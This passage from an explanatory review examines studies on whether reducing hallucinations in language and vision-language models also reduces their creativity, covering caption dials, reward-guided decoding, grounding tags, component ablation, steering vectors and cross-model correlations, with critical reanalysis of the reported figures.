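During training, ε was −1 for captions with only the found objects and +1 for captions with all the objects. Afterwards, the user can choose any value in between. At zero, the model behaves as it did before.

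To test the dial, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the objects mentioned in captions of 100 images with human annotations. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the table gives coverage and the share of mentioned objects that were wrong.

| Setting (ε) | Wrong objects, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Wrong objects, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 26.6% | 32.8% | 14.6% | 36.1% |
| +0.5 | 27.9% | 34.0% | 14.4% | 32.3% |
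| −0.5 | 24.9% | 35.9% | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| −1 | 20.9% | 33.9% | 6.4% | 34.4% |
| Original model | 25.3% | 33.6% | 16.0% | 33.4% |

The strictest setting, −1, reduced errors without lowering coverage. The larger model's error rate hardly changed between +1 and −0.5, then fell by more than half at −1. The smaller model named more objects per caption at +1 than at −1 (9.7 compared with 8.0), but covered slightly less of what was in the image.

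The larger model also put doubtful objects in brackets, and GPT-4 was instructed to skip anything in brackets when scoring, so a false object in brackets probably didn't count as an error. A separate experiment shows how much this can matter. Zhai and colleagues trained the smaller model only on the bracketed captions, without a dial, and reported that its error rate fell from 25.3% to 14.0%, the 44% reduction they highlight. They counted bracketed objects as mentions but not as errors.

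The average caption from this model had 7.63 objects without brackets, of which 17.1% were wrong, and 1.66 with brackets, of which 63.9% were wrong. That makes

0.171 × 7.63 + 0.639 × 1.66 = 1.30 + 1.06 = 2.36 false objects

The original model named 9.31 objects per caption, of which 25.3%, or 2.36, were false, about the same number as after training. Training therefore removed almost no false objects, but it put about 45% of them in brackets, so a reader can treat them with suspicion. Deleting the bracketed objects instead would have removed real ones too, because more than a third of them were real.

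The dial has little to do with the invention a story needs. It could add an umpire to a ball game, but it is unlikely to add a father who had driven all night. The bracketed objects in the training captions were all in the photos, but RAM had missed them, so the model learned to mention what is hard to see. At +1, it fills in what a scene usually contains. For one kitchen photo, it listed oranges, bananas, broccoli, wine glasses and a clock in brackets, and named several of them three times.

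### A smoother dial for coverage

A later system offers finer control, though over coverage instead of imagination. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 30 candidates for each sentence. A program gave every candidate two scores. One came from a model trained to prefer text without hallucinations. The other was an estimate of how many of the objects found by OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, the text so far had mentioned. The program kept the candidate with the highest combined score,

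w × accuracy score + (1 − w) × coverage score

and then moved on to the next sentence. The user sets *w*, and nobody has to retrain the captioning model.

| w | Wrong mentions, COCO | Recall, COCO | AMBER descriptions with an error | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| 0.75 | 4.8% | 76.8% | 17.3% | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
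| 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| Original model | 15.1% | 81.3% | 31.8% | 49.3% |

At a setting of 0.25, recall on COCO was as high as the original model's, with about half as many wrong mentions. The method can therefore avoid the loss of coverage that often follows preference training, but it has to write each sentence 30 times. Lowering the setting from 0.25 to 0 raised coverage on AMBER by only half a point, while the share of descriptions with an error rose from 38% to 65%.

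Mañas and colleagues suggest that a person with a visual impairment might prefer high precision, which is close to what blind readers have asked for. They suggest that someone generating captions as training data might accept more errors for more detail. But the coverage score rewards only what a detector can find, so no setting of *w* encourages a model to write about the grandmother in the dog story.

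### Tags for what the picture shows

A story could contain both kinds of content if the model labelled the words that refer to the picture. Oliveira and Martins de Matos (2025), in *StoryReasoning Dataset*, created stories in this form from movie frames. An example in their instructions begins:

> `<gdo char1>Sarah</gdo> <gda char1>held</gda> <gdo obj3>the ancient book</gdo>`

The tags around "Sarah" and "the ancient book" link them to a person and an object in the frame, and the tag around "held" links the action to the person doing it. The tags identify the person as "char1", so the name can be invented. The instructions also invited the model to make up backstories, motives and relationships, as long as the story remained plausible for the images.

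In the dog story, the dog, the ball, the leash and the rain would each need a tag because the story places them in the scene, but the grandmother would not. A filter could then check only the tagged words, and it would find no region of the photo to support the rain. This would depend on the model tagging correctly, since untagged rain would pass as backstory.

The dataset has 4,178 stories based on 52,016 frames. The average story covers about 12 frames in 971 words and has 150 tagged references. A program first detected the objects in each frame and used faces and general appearance to match the same person or thing across frames. Qwen2.5-VL then filled in tables of characters, objects and settings, and wrote each story from the tables and the images.

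The tags contain many mistakes. In one sample story, a couple sit on a sofa and discuss a paper that will "secure our future". The identifier obj1 belongs to a potted plant, but the story also uses it for the paper, a later document and a telephone. An automatic check confirmed that every identifier existed and that its box lay inside the image, but not that the word matched the object in the box. A reader who points at "phone" in the dataset's viewer could therefore see a plant.

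A missing tag doesn't show that something was invented. In the stories, 96% of uses of "I" have no tag because they mostly occur in dialogue, yet the speaker may be visible in the image. A filter that deleted every untagged word would remove these uses of "I". Trusting every tag would also cause errors, such as accepting a telephone whose tag points to a plant.

Oliveira and Martins de Matos trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the dataset and had other language models count the hallucinations in stories from before and after training:

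| Hallucinations per story | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects | 1.84 | 1.54 |
| Attributes | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| Relations and actions | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Surroundings | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Total | 4.06 | 3.56 |

The total fell by 12%, a modest improvement. The judges didn't agree closely on hallucinations, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the trained model's stories, 83% of the characters matched the reference annotations, but only 46% of the objects did.

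The hallucination count may also include welcome inventions. The researchers defined an object hallucination as a character or object that is in none of the frames, so a judge who applied this strictly would count a dead grandmother mentioned only in a character's backstory. Part of the reduction could therefore come from stories with less backstory. The published scores measure accuracy, not inventiveness, so they can't rule this out.

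### Disabling the parts that support creative writing

Tags and dials don't change the model's own tendency to invent. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) report evidence from two text-only models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that the parts of a model that produce inventions overlap with those that produce errors. A developer may therefore be unable to weaken the parts that produce errors without also affecting invention.

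They divided each model into small components. Each attention head was one component, and each layer's other main block, which processes every token separately, was split into four. To disable a component, they replaced its output with its average output over many texts. This method, called mean ablation, keeps the component's usual contribution but removes its response to the current text. Setting the output to zero would disturb the model more.

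The researchers measured how much disabling each component lowered the model's scores on two tests of story writing. In the first, the model gets three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes up to five sentences that avoid the obvious plot. It is scored on surprise, which is how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. In the second, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements, and GPT-4 rates the result. The researchers ranked the components on each test, averaged the two rankings, and took the ten that mattered most in each model.

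They then disabled these ten components one at a time while the model answered 2,000 factual questions from each of two collections. For comparison, they did the same with 200 randomly chosen components. On both collections, disabling several of the ten raised accuracy far more than disabling the random ones did. The average length of the answers hardly changed.

Many of the corrected answers had originally named something that often occurs with the right answer, much as a caption might mention a fork that isn't in the image because there is a plate. Asked where the 2006 World Cup took place, Qwen answered Italy, which won it, but with a component disabled it answered Germany, which hosted it. Llama's answer for Joan Jett's backing group changed from the Runaways, another band she played in, to the Blackhearts. Other corrections changed only the form of the answer. One question asked for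 the decade in which the New Model Army was created, and "1645" was marked wrong while "1640s" was marked right. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-phrased answers.

Only some of the top ten components beat the random ones. The paper gives examples of corrected answers for four components in Llama and five in Qwen. The others supported creative writing without clearly causing factual errors, so the components involved in the two only partly overlap. The nine with examples are all in the middle of the models, between layers 10 and 17. Sandhu and colleagues drew their random components from the same layers as the ones they tested, but Glazer and colleagues don't describe doing this, so the gains could partly reflect the effect of disabling any middle-layer component.

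### Steering toward and away from creativity

In their second experiment, which doesn't depend on that comparison, the researchers had each model write two stories for each of 50 sets of three words, one from the creative instructions and one from plain instructions. They averaged the model's internal vectors at one middle layer over each group of stories and subtracted the plain average from the creative one. The resulting direction, *v*, separates creative from ordinary writing. While the model wrote, they added αv at every token, with α between −2 and +2.

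| α | Correct answers, Llama | Surprise, Llama | Correct answers, Qwen | Surprise, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Adding any large vector might damage a model and lower its accuracy, but damage would not explain why subtracting the same vector raises accuracy. In both models, when accuracy rose by four or five points, the surprise score fell by about a quarter. The relation is uneven, though, since with α at −1.5, Llama's stories were less surprising than usual but its accuracy was no better.

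The researchers also computed a second direction, from correct to wrong answers, and compared it with *v*. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. For a direction representing positive and negative sentiment, the similarity to *v* was −0.46 in Qwen and −0.07 in Llama. The researchers conclude that reducing hallucinations through these components or directions will also reduce creativity at least somewhat.

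That conclusion covers two models of similar size and one kind of hallucination, a wrong short answer from memory with no image or document to check it against. Surprise is also a rough measure of creativity, because a story that jumps between unrelated events can score well. The researchers did check that disabling components didn't make the text noticeably less fluent.

In *FlexAC*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on errors about images. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe photos normally, then used blurred photos and special prompts to make it hallucinate. They took the difference between the model's internal vectors in the two cases as a direction and added it to the middle layers at various strengths. Between the lowest and highest strengths, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from about 39% to 54%, and a creativity score rose from about 83 to 88.

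The creativity test asked the model for nouns unrelated to the image, so anything that weakened the image's influence would tend to raise both scores. The link is therefore less impressive than it looks, since the blurred photos could have produced a direction that weakens that influence. Steering the other way also had the familiar drawback of lowering recall. With the full method, the share of Qwen-VL's captions that named an absent object fell from 40.6% to 19.2%, while recall fell from 71.7% to 62.5%.

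### Evidence that the two can come apart

The cost seems to depend on how one reduces hallucination. He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, had found a broadly consistent trade-off across the layers and sizes of several language models. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, instead compared three established remedies, using text-only models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters:

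- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts a text, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
- DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions from the last layer's, which favors words that the later layers have made more likely. SIRA makes a similar comparison for images.
- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt. The researchers tested this only on programming problems, because stories have no obvious documents to retrieve.

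On a story-writing test, Chain of Verification increased variety of wording by 5% to 8% in two Llama models and about 2% in Mistral. DoLa reduced it by about 8% in the smallest model and 2% to 3% in the others. Retrieval had no consistent effect on how original the models' programs were. None of the three methods had much effect on how well the models met a task's requirements.

If one remedy makes stories more varied and another makes them less varied, then not every remedy has to reduce creativity. The pattern also fits the findings of Glazer and colleagues better than it first appears. DoLa, which changes the calculation inside the model, reduced variety, while Chain of Verification, which works on a finished draft, did not. This suggests that the stage at which a remedy acts may matter, but the evidence is weak because it covers only one remedy of each kind.

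However, the experiment has a large gap because Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity without checking whether the remedies reduced hallucination in the same texts. A story contains few facts to verify, so Chain of Verification may have worked mainly by giving the model a second draft. The score for stories counts distinct sequences of two to four words, so varied phrasing raises it regardless of how much of the story is invented.

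In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored imagination and hallucination in the same responses. They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks, such as writing a story from a sheet of facts or finding a new use for an object. They counted new content as imagination if the task allowed it and as hallucination if it didn't. They then correlated seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination, using three ways of calculating the scores. Of the 189 correlations, 23 passed all their statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative. For instance, models that wrote more imaginative stories within the given facts added fewer unsupported details (a correlation of −0.66).

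The pattern also held for individual tasks. All 55 tasks with enough variation to test had a negative correlation between the two scores, with a median of −0.63. On this evidence, imagination is partly the skill of knowing a task's limits and working within them. The researchers call imagination an antidote to hallucination, which correlations can't establish.

Part of the result follows from the definitions, because most of the scores give less credit for imagination when a response breaks the rules of its task. However, the link between stories and unsupported details was almost as strong without this adjustment (−0.60). General ability also explains some of the result. Over all the tasks, the correlation shrank from −0.41 to −0.09 when the researchers controlled for ability, though the 22 specific correlations remained. When two people rated the responses without seeing the scores, the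 correlation was only −0.14.

The two sets of findings can both be true, because one compares different models and the other changes a single model. An invented example shows how:

| Model | Setting | Welcome inventions per story | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | cautious | 1 | 4 |
| Weaker | free | 3 | 6 |
| Stronger | cautious | 4 | 1 |
| Stronger | free | 6 | 3 |

In each model, the freer setting adds both inventions and errors, as steering did. Between the models, the one with more inventions makes fewer errors, as in the study of 79 models. A developer could then get more inventions and fewer errors by choosing a better model, but would still have to trade one against the other when adjusting it.

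The studies also measure different things. In the dog story, both the rain and the grandmother could raise a surprise score, which doesn't measure whether the task permits them. Tang and colleagues would credit the grandmother and penalize the rain. Their raters accepted about a fifth of all unsupported content, and between 18.7% and 22.8% of each kind of hallucination, so a filter couldn't separate acceptable inventions from unacceptable ones simply by allowing one kind and blocking the rest.

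None of these experiments tested whether a model can stop adding unwanted details, like the rain, while still adding wanted ones, like the grandmother. Testing this would require steering a vision-language model while it writes stories about photos and counting the two kinds of addition separately.
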